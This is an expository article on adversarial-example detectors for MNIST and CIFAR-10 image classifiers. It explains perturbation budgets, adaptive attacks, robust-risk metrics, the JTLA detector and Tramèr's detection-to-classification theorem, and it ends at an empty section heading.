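# Detectors of adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10: their robustness claims measured against robust classifiers

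## Detectors, perturbation budgets and error rates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model label it wrongly. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph of a truck by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels it "frog". Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors demonstrated such attacks on neural networks in 2013. Researchers first tried to build networks that would label the altered images correctly, but by 2017 they had had little success. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no defence had yet done so.

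Many researchers therefore turned to detecting adversarial examples, which looked easier because a detector need not recover what the original picture showed. An adversarial example detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject", for inputs that seem to have been tampered with. Since 2017, researchers have reported low miss rates for such detectors on two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, in some cases for attacks that make large changes to the image. To judge those reports, a reader has to know how the experimenters ran the attack, what units they measured it in, and which mistakes they counted.

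### Images, norms and budgets

MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and frogs. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST is much easier to classify. Carlini and Wagner's networks correctly labelled 99.4% of MNIST test images and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images. Carlini and Wagner also warned that a defence which gives some protection on MNIST may give none on CIFAR-10.

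Let each number run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and let $\delta = \hat{x} - x$ be the difference between the altered image $\hat{x}$ and the original $x$. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The l2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single value. An experimenter fixes a budget, $\epsilon$, and allows the attacker any perturbation whose norm stays within it. The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explicitly state the assumption that small changes under the chosen measure should not change the true class.

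If an attacker changes every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1, the perturbation has an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of $\sqrt{784} \times 0.1 = 2.8$. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale) gives an l2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that researchers usually test MNIST at l-infinity budgets of 0.1 or 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and that nobody seemed to have justified those numbers.

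An l-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST limits the l2 norm to 2.8, but an l2 budget of 2.8 does not limit the l-infinity norm to 0.1. It allows an attacker to turn seven black pixels fully white and leave the rest unchanged, since $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. The actual perturbation can also be smaller than the nominal budget, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and a black background pixel cannot get darker. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore lists the average measured norms of its MNIST attacks as well as their nominal budgets.

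None of these numbers means anything until one knows the pixel scale. Programmers often standardise images before feeding them to a network: they subtract the average pixel value of the training set and divide by its standard deviation. For MNIST those constants are 0.1307 and 0.3081, as a few lines of code in the forum thread *MNIST mean and std* confirm from the 60,000 training images, and tutorials such as CERN's *Classifier for the MNIST dataset using PyTorch* have them built in. The subtraction cancels when one takes the difference of two images. The division does not:

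$$\left\| \frac{\hat{x} - 0.1307}{0.3081} - \frac{x - 0.1307}{0.3081} \right\|_2 = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|_2}{0.3081} \approx 3.2\,\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 .$$

An l2 norm of 9 in standardised units is the same perturbation as a norm of about 2.8 on the raw 0-to-1 pixel scale. Rescaling pixels to run from −1 to 1 doubles every norm, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 255 multiplies it by 255. Careful experimenters set the budget on the raw scale and convert it when the network takes standardised inputs, as the appendix of *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) describes. Norms below are on the 0-to-1 scale unless stated otherwise.

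### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most strong attacks are optimisation problems. The l2 attack that Carlini and Wagner use, probably the most common one in papers on detectors, searches for the image $\hat{x}$ that minimises

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(\hat{x}),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the network gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ sets how much that matters relative to keeping the change small. The search follows the network's gradients, which tell the attacker how the output responds to each pixel.

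In a fixed attack, the experimenter runs this search against the classifier alone, then checks whether the detector catches the results. This represents an attacker who does not know that a detector exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, with complete knowledge of it. Against a detector, this usually means rewriting $\ell$ so that it is small only when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the image.

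A detector that flags nearly every image from a fixed attack can fail completely against an attack aimed at it. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt one MNIST detector, a network with an additional class for adversarial images, and it flagged 98.5% of the images from their fixed attack. When they aimed the same attack at the network with the additional class, it succeeded every time, and the average l2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Carlini and colleagues later called tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Adaptive attacks can also be weak, because an attacker who knows the defence perfectly can still choose a loss function $\ell$ that is hard to minimise. The attack then fails for reasons unrelated to the detector.

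### Three kinds of risk

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) gives three definitions that make detectors and ordinary classifiers comparable. Let $(x, y)$ be a random image with its correct label, $f$ the model, $\bot$ the output "reject", and $d$ the chosen distance. $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so its average $\mathbb{E}$ is the share of images for which the statement holds.

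The *risk* is the error rate on clean images:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big].$$

The *robust risk* is the share of images for which at least one perturbation within the budget (including no perturbation at all) produces a wrong label:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\Big].$$

The *robust risk with detection* is the version for models that may reject:

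$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big].$$

A detector succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every perturbed version within the budget, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the second quantity, and robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus the third.

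The clause $f(x) \neq y$ in the last formula counts a rejected clean image as an error, because $\bot$ is not the correct label. Without that clause, a detector that rejects everything would score best, since no attack would get past it, but it would be useless. The formula treats rejecting a clean image as just as bad as mislabelling it, which may be too harsh where a human can step in. It may also be too lenient, because rejecting an image with one pixel altered by one grey level doesn't count as an error. Carlini and colleagues point out that some applications need correct labels for inputs with a bit of ordinary noise.

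Most of the difficulty in these formulas comes from the maximum. Nobody can try every $\hat{x}$ within the budget, so experimenters run an attack and count its successes. Each success proves that the model fails on that image, but where the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

### From detection rates to robust accuracy

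Detector papers seldom report robust risk with detection. They more often report the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of adversarial inputs that it lets through.

These two rates and the clean error are enough for a bound. For a given test image, a detector can fail in three ways:

- the underlying classifier mislabels the clean image;
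- the detector rejects the clean image;
- some perturbed version within the budget passes the detector with a wrong label.

The share of images with at least one of these failures cannot exceed the sum of the three separate shares. The first share is the clean error and the second is the FPR. The third is at most the FNR, provided that the FNR comes from the strongest attack possible. Hence

$$1 - R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{clean error}).$$

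Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images. Of the clean images, the classifier mislabels 50 and the detector rejects 100. When an attacker produces one adversarial version of each image, 150 evade the detector and receive a wrong label. The lower bound on robust accuracy with detection is then 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 70%. The true figure may be higher because the failures may overlap. For example, the detector may well reject a badly drawn digit that the classifier also mislabels. If the other failures all fell within the group of 150, only 150 images would fail and the robust accuracy with detection would be 85%. The true figure for this attack is therefore between 70% and 85%. If the designer makes the detector stricter, so that it misses only 8% of attacks but rejects 20% of clean images, the bound drops to 67% even though the miss rate has almost halved.

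If the experimenters used a weaker attack than the strongest one available, the true FNR is higher than the reported one, and the right-hand side of the inequality no longer bounds what the detector achieves. It then shows only what the published numbers imply. Tramèr uses the inequality in this sense, to apply a theorem to detectors' published figures. By that theorem, any detector robust at budget $\epsilon$ can be turned into a slow classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$.

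### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the share of attacks caught, 1 − FNR, on the vertical axis. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

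Many papers report only the AUROC, and no robust accuracy follows from it. Consider two more invented detectors, both with a clean error of 5% and an AUROC of 0.9. With detector A, nine tenths of the adversarial images score above every clean image and the remaining tenth score below every clean image. With detector B, one tenth of the *clean* images score above every adversarial image and the other clean images score below them all. Now set both thresholds so that 1% of clean images are false alarms:

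| | AUROC | FPR | FNR | Lower bound on robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9 | 1% | 10% | 84% |
| Detector B | 0.9 | 1% | 100% | none (the sum exceeds 100%) |

At this setting, detector B catches no attacks. It becomes useful only if rejecting a tenth of all clean images is acceptable. Even when the threshold can be chosen freely, the AUROC does not determine how low a detector's error rates can be. At an AUROC of 0.9, the smallest achievable sum of FPR and FNR may lie anywhere from 10% to about 45%, depending on the shape of the ROC curve. The AUROC also does not include the clean error.

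For this reason, Tramèr's survey of published detectors focuses on those with a directly reported robust error or matched pairs of FPR and FNR. Carlini and Wagner asked for such pairs in 2017 and suggested reporting at least the share of attacks detected at an FPR of 1%. They noted that plain accuracy has the same defect as the AUROC, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a clean image but worthless if it rejects many. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram et al., 2020), which introduced the JTLA detector, omits the full AUROC because it tends to look too good when attacks are rare. It instead reports the partial area below a chosen FPR, such as 20%. This excludes the least relevant part of the curve but still averages over many thresholds, while the bound requires a single point on it.

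### Adversarial training and certification

The natural comparison for a detector is a classifier that withstands attacks without rejecting any inputs. There are two main ways to get one. One is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked versions of its training images with the correct labels. At each step, the training program usually looks for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, then adjusts the network to classify the perturbed image better. Tramèr describes adversarial training as the only empirical defence that has stood the test of time, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, and the measured robustness is again only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it.

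Certification uses a proof instead of an attack. For a given image, an algorithm proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the model's label. Carlini and colleagues stress that the proof covers only that image. The algorithm may also fail to find a proof for an image on which the model is robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

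Results for either kind of classifier apply only to the perturbation budget tested. Risse and colleagues attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks at different l-infinity budgets. At 1/255, an adversarially trained network failed on 38% of images and one trained for provable robustness failed on 43%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network did worse, failing on 92% of images compared with 73% for the other.

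## The view that a network's internal statistics expose attacks

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer takes in the pixel values, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and the last layer produces the logits, one score per class. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is the image's representation at that layer. In the later layers of a trained network, images of the same class tend to have representations that are close together, even when their pixels differ a lot.

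When an attack makes a network classify a truck as a frog, the image still looks like a truck, but its logits have to resemble those of a frog. Designers of detectors therefore expect some representation between the pixels and the logits to be unusual for a truck, for a frog or for both. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) describes a detector that applies this idea almost literally. Its network classifies an image by its similarity to a set of computer-generated example pictures, so an attacked truck usually has to match one of the frog pictures most closely to get the label "frog". A second network then checks whether the image and that picture show the same kind of object.

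If a picture of a truck is labelled "frog", a detector only has to establish that something is wrong with the label. It doesn't have to identify the truck, because it can discard the image, as Nakka and Salzmann point out.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) gave the argument a geometric form. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers believe that they lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Moving along the manifold can change the subject of a picture. An adversarial perturbation leaves the subject unchanged, so the paper explicitly assumes that it pushes the image off the manifold. The attacked image may then end up far from the real images of the wrong class, where a measure of distance will detect it, or close to them and near the boundary between the two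 classes, where the network's predictions should be unstable. An image that lies close to the wrong class and far from any boundary is harder to detect.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. A suitable statistical test can detect any difference between two distributions if it has enough samples. This argument is hard to dispute, but it applies to large collections of attacked images made in some fixed way. An individual attacked image may still look normal, and an attacker may be able to switch to a method whose results are harder to tell apart from clean images.

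### Five detection scores

Besides the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector papers use a few standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat that step many times with smaller changes, keeping the total change within the budget. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few influential pixels.

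Feinman and colleagues combine two scores. One is a density estimate, which adds up how close the image's representation $\phi(x)$ in the last hidden layer is to those of the training images $X_t$ of the predicted class $t$:

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\big(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2 / \sigma^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how fast closeness falls off with distance. The other score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on at test time, run each image through the network 50 times and measure how much the outputs vary. They then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, to separate clean from attacked images by these two numbers. The two scores can make up for each other. A version of BIM that pushes images well past the class boundary raised the dropout variance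 of only 4% of CIFAR-10 images, but it lowered the density estimate of 98.8%. For five attacks pooled together, the AUROC was 92.59% on MNIST and 85.54% on CIFAR-10. The average l2 norms of the attacks ranged from 2.62 to 6.22 on MNIST and from 0.48 to 3.45 on CIFAR-10.

The statistical test of Grosse and colleagues compares the raw pixels of a whole batch of inputs with those of a sample of training images. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the two sets' averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. On MNIST, 50 FGSM images or 100 JSMA images were enough for the test to detect the attack in all 200 repetitions. Because a batch test can't identify which inputs are adversarial, Grosse and colleagues also retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. When trained and tested on the same kind of attack, the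 new classifier put at least 99.78% of MNIST FGSM images with a budget of 0.2 or more into that class, and 83.76% of MNIST JSMA images, at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A classifier trained only on FGSM images detected just 9.63% of JSMA images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, and Carlini and Wagner found the batch test ineffective against theirs.

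Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate how many dimensions the data seem to have around an image. In a space of $m$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the $m$-th power of its radius, so one can infer $m$ from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, the estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

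$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\log (r_k/r_1) + \log (r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log (r_k/r_k)}.$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7, while four at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. Clean images should have low LID because they lie on a manifold with few dimensions. An attacker can change every pixel independently, so an attacked image should lie off the manifold, have neighbours from several classes, and have a higher LID. Ma and colleagues estimate LID at every layer, using 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 clean images, and train a logistic regression on these estimates. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector's AUROC was 99.24% on MNIST and 98.94% on CIFAR-10, but against a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10 it was only 82.38%. Ma and colleagues ran all attacks with default settings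 and presented the detector as a proof of concept. Lu, Chen and Yu soon reported, in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018), that LID was ineffective on adversarial images made using a different network.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the distance from an image's representation $f(x)$ to the mean $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

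$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how clean images spread around their class means. Multiplying by its inverse gives the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Lee and colleagues compute the score at many layers and weight the layers with a logistic regression trained on attacked images. They did not test on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with a 34-layer network, the AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack was 95.84%, or 93.90% when they trained the weights on FGSM images alone. The paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate, which would be a stronger result, but the results table labels the figure AUROC. For LID, Lee and colleagues measured 82.23% in the same test, far below what Ma and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10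 with a different network, so such figures don't carry over well between papers. There is also some doubt about why the score works, since *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without class information does about as well.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to the input and watch the logits. They reason that an attacker's search fits the perturbation so closely to one particular image that noise will partly undo it, and the logit of the true class will recover. For an image with predicted label $y$, they compute for every other class $z$ how much the noise $\eta$ moves the logits $f$ from $y$ towards $z$ on average:

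$$g_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\,(f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)) - (f_z(x) - f_y(x))\,\big].$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues standardise the shift for each pair using its mean and standard deviation on clean training images. The detector rejects an image if the standardised shift towards any class exceeds a threshold. Against PGD on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, it caught 99% of attacks at a false-positive rate below 1%. The shift also indicates the likely true class, and using it to correct labels gave an accuracy of 96% on clean images and 92% on attacked ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) objects to the premise, calling it a common misconception that peculiarities of standard attacks can be used to detect all adversarial examples.

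### How JTLA computes its score

The JTLA detector from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* is partly a response to these designs. Raghuram and his co-authors object that the detectors of Feinman, Ma and Lee must be trained on known attacks and therefore often fail on new ones. The scores of Feinman and Roth use only one layer of the network, and LID does not use the network's predicted class.

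Raghuram and colleagues also make the underlying hypothesis more precise. They expect an attacked image to be fairly typical of its true class but unusual for the class that the network predicts. It need not be unusual among natural images in general, because the attacker started from a real image and changed it very little. JTLA therefore compares each input with every class separately.

JTLA needs a reference set of clean, labelled images from outside the network's training set. It runs them through the network and stores their representations at several layers, from the pixels to the logits (five on MNIST, eight on CIFAR-10). Since a layer can have tens of thousands of dimensions, JTLA first projects most layers to fewer dimensions in a way that roughly preserves which images are neighbours. For a new input, it finds the $k$ nearest reference images at each layer and counts how many belong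 to each class. It sets $k = \lceil n^{0.4} \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of reference images, which gives 37 neighbours for 8,000 images.

JTLA then measures how far these counts $k_1, \dots, k_m$ deviate from what is normal for the predicted class $\hat{c}$. Let $\pi_{i|\hat{c}}$ be the typical share of class $i$ among the neighbours of clean images with predicted label $\hat{c}$. The multinomial likelihood-ratio statistic is

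$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i \log \frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_{i|\hat{c}}}.$$

The statistic is zero when the counts match the typical shares and grows as the counts move away from them. A class with no neighbours adds nothing to the sum. JTLA computes the same statistic for each possible true class, estimating the typical shares from the reference images that really belong to that class.

Here is an invented case with three classes and ten neighbours. At some layer, clean images of each class typically have 80% of their neighbours in their own class and 10% in each of the other two. An attacker has altered a truck so that the network labels it "frog", and its neighbours at this layer are 3 frogs, 6 trucks and 1 ship. The expected counts for a frog are 8, 1 and 1, so

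$$T_{\text{frog}} = 3\log\tfrac{3}{8} + 6\log\tfrac{6}{1} + 1\log\tfrac{1}{1} \approx -2.9 + 10.8 + 0 = 7.8.$$

For a truck, the expected counts are 1, 8 and 1, which gives

$$T_{\text{truck}} = 3\log\tfrac{3}{1} + 6\log\tfrac{6}{8} + 1\log\tfrac{1}{1} \approx 3.3 - 1.7 + 0 = 1.6.$$

The same calculation for a ship gives about 12.0. At this layer, the neighbours fit a truck much better than the predicted frog.

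Values of $T$ can't be compared directly across layers, because in some layers even clean images have very mixed neighbours. JTLA therefore converts each value into a p-value, the share of clean reference images of the class in question whose statistic is at least as large. If 2% of clean images labelled "frog" have a statistic of 7.8 or more at this layer, the p-value for "frog" is 0.02, and if 40% of those labelled "truck" have a statistic of 1.6 or more, the p-value for "truck" is 0.40. For clean inputs, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, so they can be compared across layers.

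Raghuram and colleagues offer two main ways to combine the layers. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, which amounts to multiplying them:

$$\log q = \sum_{\ell} \log p_\ell .$$

If a second layer gives p-values of 0.05 for "frog" and 0.50 for "truck", the combined values are 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. JTLA can also include p-values for pairs of layers, which give the chance that a clean image deviates at least as much at both layers. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but they are dependent because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output.

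The other method, aK-LPE, avoids this assumption. It treats the statistics $T$ from all layers as the coordinates of a single point $\mathbf{t}$, and computes $G(\mathbf{t})$, the average distance from that point to a range of its nearest neighbours among the corresponding points for clean images. A point in a sparse region has a large $G$. The p-value is the share of clean points $\mathbf{t}_n$ that lie in regions at least as sparse:

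$$q(\mathbf{t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{G(\mathbf{t}) \le G(\mathbf{t}_n)\}.$$

This captures combinations of values that are rare together even though each is common alone, such as typical frog neighbours in the network's early layers and typical truck neighbours in its late layers. But the estimate is accurate only with many clean images per class.

The final score compares the best alternative class with the predicted one:

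$$S = \log \frac{\max_{c \neq \hat{c}}\, q_c}{q_{\hat{c}}}.$$

For the attacked truck, the score is log(0.20 / 0.001) ≈ 5.3. A clean frog might have a combined p-value of 0.30 for "frog" and at most 0.0003 for any other class, which gives a score of about −6.9. A clean image that the network has misclassified should fall in between. The user can set the rejection threshold from clean images alone, for example so that JTLA rejects 1% of them.

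### JTLA's results on standard attacks

Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on networks without adversarial training. On MNIST they used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which labels 99.12% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10 they used a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) with a clean accuracy of 95.45%. They split each test set into five parts, fitted the detector on four and measured its performance on the fifth, then rotated the parts.

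Their main measure is average precision. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are adversarial, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that scores images at random has an average precision equal to the share of attacked images in the test, so the figure depends on how many attacks the experimenter includes. Like the AUROC, average precision does not show the detector's error rates at any one threshold.

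On CIFAR-10, JTLA with Fisher's method reached an average precision of 0.966 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.771 against PGD with an l-infinity budget of 1/255. The partial area under the ROC curve, for false-positive rates up to 20%, was 0.94 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.78 against PGD. The PGD budget is tiny, allowing each color value to change by at most one brightness step, for an l2 norm of at most 0.22. Raghuram and colleagues tested the mildest setting of each attack because small perturbations are harder to detect. With aK-LPE in place of Fisher's method, the average precision was 0.965 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.744 against PGD. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that aK-LPE did no better because it had too few images per class, between 500 and 5,000.

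They also measured how much the inner layers contribute, by running the detector on the logits alone. Besides CIFAR-10, this comparison covers SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The average precision was:

| Dataset and attack | All layers | Logits only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 | 0.771 | 0.740 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.963 | 0.914 |
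| SVHN, PGD at 1/255 | 0.738 | 0.635 |

The inner layers clearly help on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 they help a little against PGD and not at all against the Carlini-Wagner attack, where JTLA has its best result, 0.966. Raghuram and colleagues attribute this to the attack being defined in terms of the logits. If so, the 0.966 is evidence that the attack leaves traces in the network's output, but it is weak evidence about the inner layers. Testing pairs of layers as well as single ones did not significantly improve results either. Comparing the predicted class with the best alternative, instead of using the predicted class alone, helped in every test, though on CIFAR-10 only by 0.004 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.022 against PGD.

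### Why the authors considered the evidence sufficient

JTLA learns only from clean images, and a fixed rule determines its one adjustable setting, the number of neighbours. It therefore cannot overfit to particular attacks in the way that the additional class of Grosse and colleagues did when it caught nearly all FGSM images but few JSMA images. This advantage is limited because Raghuram and colleagues compared the variants of their method on the same PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks that they used to evaluate it, and because a detector that has not learned from attacks can still depend on properties that the standard attacks share.

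They also ran five competing methods on the same networks and images, which avoids comparing figures from different papers. Three were Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, Ma and colleagues' LID and Roth and colleagues' detector. The other two, deep k-nearest neighbours and the trust score, measure how far one can trust a classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, JTLA had the highest average precision in almost every test. The Mahalanobis detector, Roth and colleagues' detector and deep k-nearest neighbours each did well on some attacks and failed on others, and LID did poorly in nearly every test.

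On MNIST, by contrast, Roth and colleagues' detector and the trust score did as well as JTLA or slightly better against the Carlini-Wagner attack and FGSM. Roth and colleagues' detector was the best against PGD, where most of the methods had a partial area above 0.95. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an easy case, in which attacked images show very distinctive patterns at the network's last layers. Since quite different detectors do equally well on MNIST, a high score there is weak evidence for any particular explanation of why a detector works.

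In another experiment, the detectors that learn from attacks were trained on one attack and tested on another, with the strength of both varying. When the test attack was PGD, JTLA and the Mahalanobis detector did best on CIFAR-10. When it was Carlini-Wagner, Roth and colleagues' detector did best, followed by JTLA. Raghuram and colleagues think the detector's noise test suits this attack particularly well because the attack shifts the logits of one class relative to another, which is what the test measures.

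All of these are fixed attacks, aimed at the classifier alone. Raghuram and colleagues knew that earlier detectors had failed against attackers who took the detector into account, so they also designed an attack that pulls an image's representations towards those of reference images from the wrong class. JTLA outperformed the five other methods in most of those tests too.

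## The view that detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying them correctly

Tramèr argues that detecting an adversarial example is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, whereas these detectors were designed on the assumption that it is much easier. Any detector that withstands all perturbations of norm up to $\epsilon$ can be converted, with no further training, into a classifier that withstands all perturbations of norm up to $\epsilon/2$, though the classifier may take too long to run in practice.

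Tramèr illustrates the point with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Claim A is that a classifier achieves 90% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Claim B is that a detector achieves 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt claim A, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at that budget. Claim B is harder to judge because detectors have no comparable track record. But if claim B is true, a classifier as robust as the one in claim A exists, and the detector in effect provides a way to build it.

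### Building a classifier from a detector

Tramèr's classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ uses the detector $f_{\text{det}}$ as a component and handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
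3. If no such input exists, output a random label.

The theorem states that if the detector has risk $R(f_{\text{det}}) = \alpha$ and robust risk with detection $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) = \beta$, then

$$R(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \beta .$$

Suppose inputs are single numbers instead of images, and clean inputs equal 2 for class A and 8 for class B. A detector labels everything below 3 as A and everything from 7 up as B, and rejects the rest. This detector is robust at $\epsilon = 4$. An attacker can move 2 to any number from −2 to 6, which the detector labels A or rejects, and can move 8 to any number from 4 to 12, which it labels B or rejects.

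The constructed classifier should withstand changes of up to 2. If the attacker moves an input from 2 to 4, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches from 2 to 6. The only accepted numbers in that range are below 3, so the classifier correctly answers A. If the attacker moves the input to 5.5 instead, the detector still rejects it, but the search runs from 3.5 to 7.5 and finds only numbers labelled B, so the classifier answers incorrectly. The theorem permits this error because the change of 3.5 exceeds 2.

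No classifier could match this detector at $\epsilon = 4$, because the number 5 is at distance 3 from both clean inputs. A detector can reject 5, but a classifier must label it, and either label is wrong for one of the two inputs.

To prove the theorem, take a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$, and suppose that the classifier gives a wrong label $\hat{y}$ to some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. This can happen in three ways.

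- **The detector accepted $\hat{x}$ and labelled it $\hat{y}$.** Then the detector itself fails on $x$, since $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$.
- **The detector rejected $\hat{x}$, and the search found an accepted input $x'$ with label $\hat{y}$.** By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so
$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon .$$
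The detector therefore accepts a wrongly labelled input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and fails on $x$.
- **The detector rejected everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the random label was wrong.** The clean image $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so the detector rejected a clean image, which counts as a failure.

So the detector fails at $\epsilon$ on every image where the classifier fails at $\epsilon/2$, which gives the bound on robust risk. On clean images, the classifier outputs the detector's label whenever the detector gives one, so its clean error can't be higher than the detector's.

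The last case depends on counting a rejected clean image as an error. Otherwise the theorem would fail for a detector that rejects everything, since the classifier built from it would output only guesses. The proof also works whichever accepted input the search returns, because if the detector is as robust as its designers claim, every accepted input within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ has the right label.

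### The same factor of two in error-correcting codes

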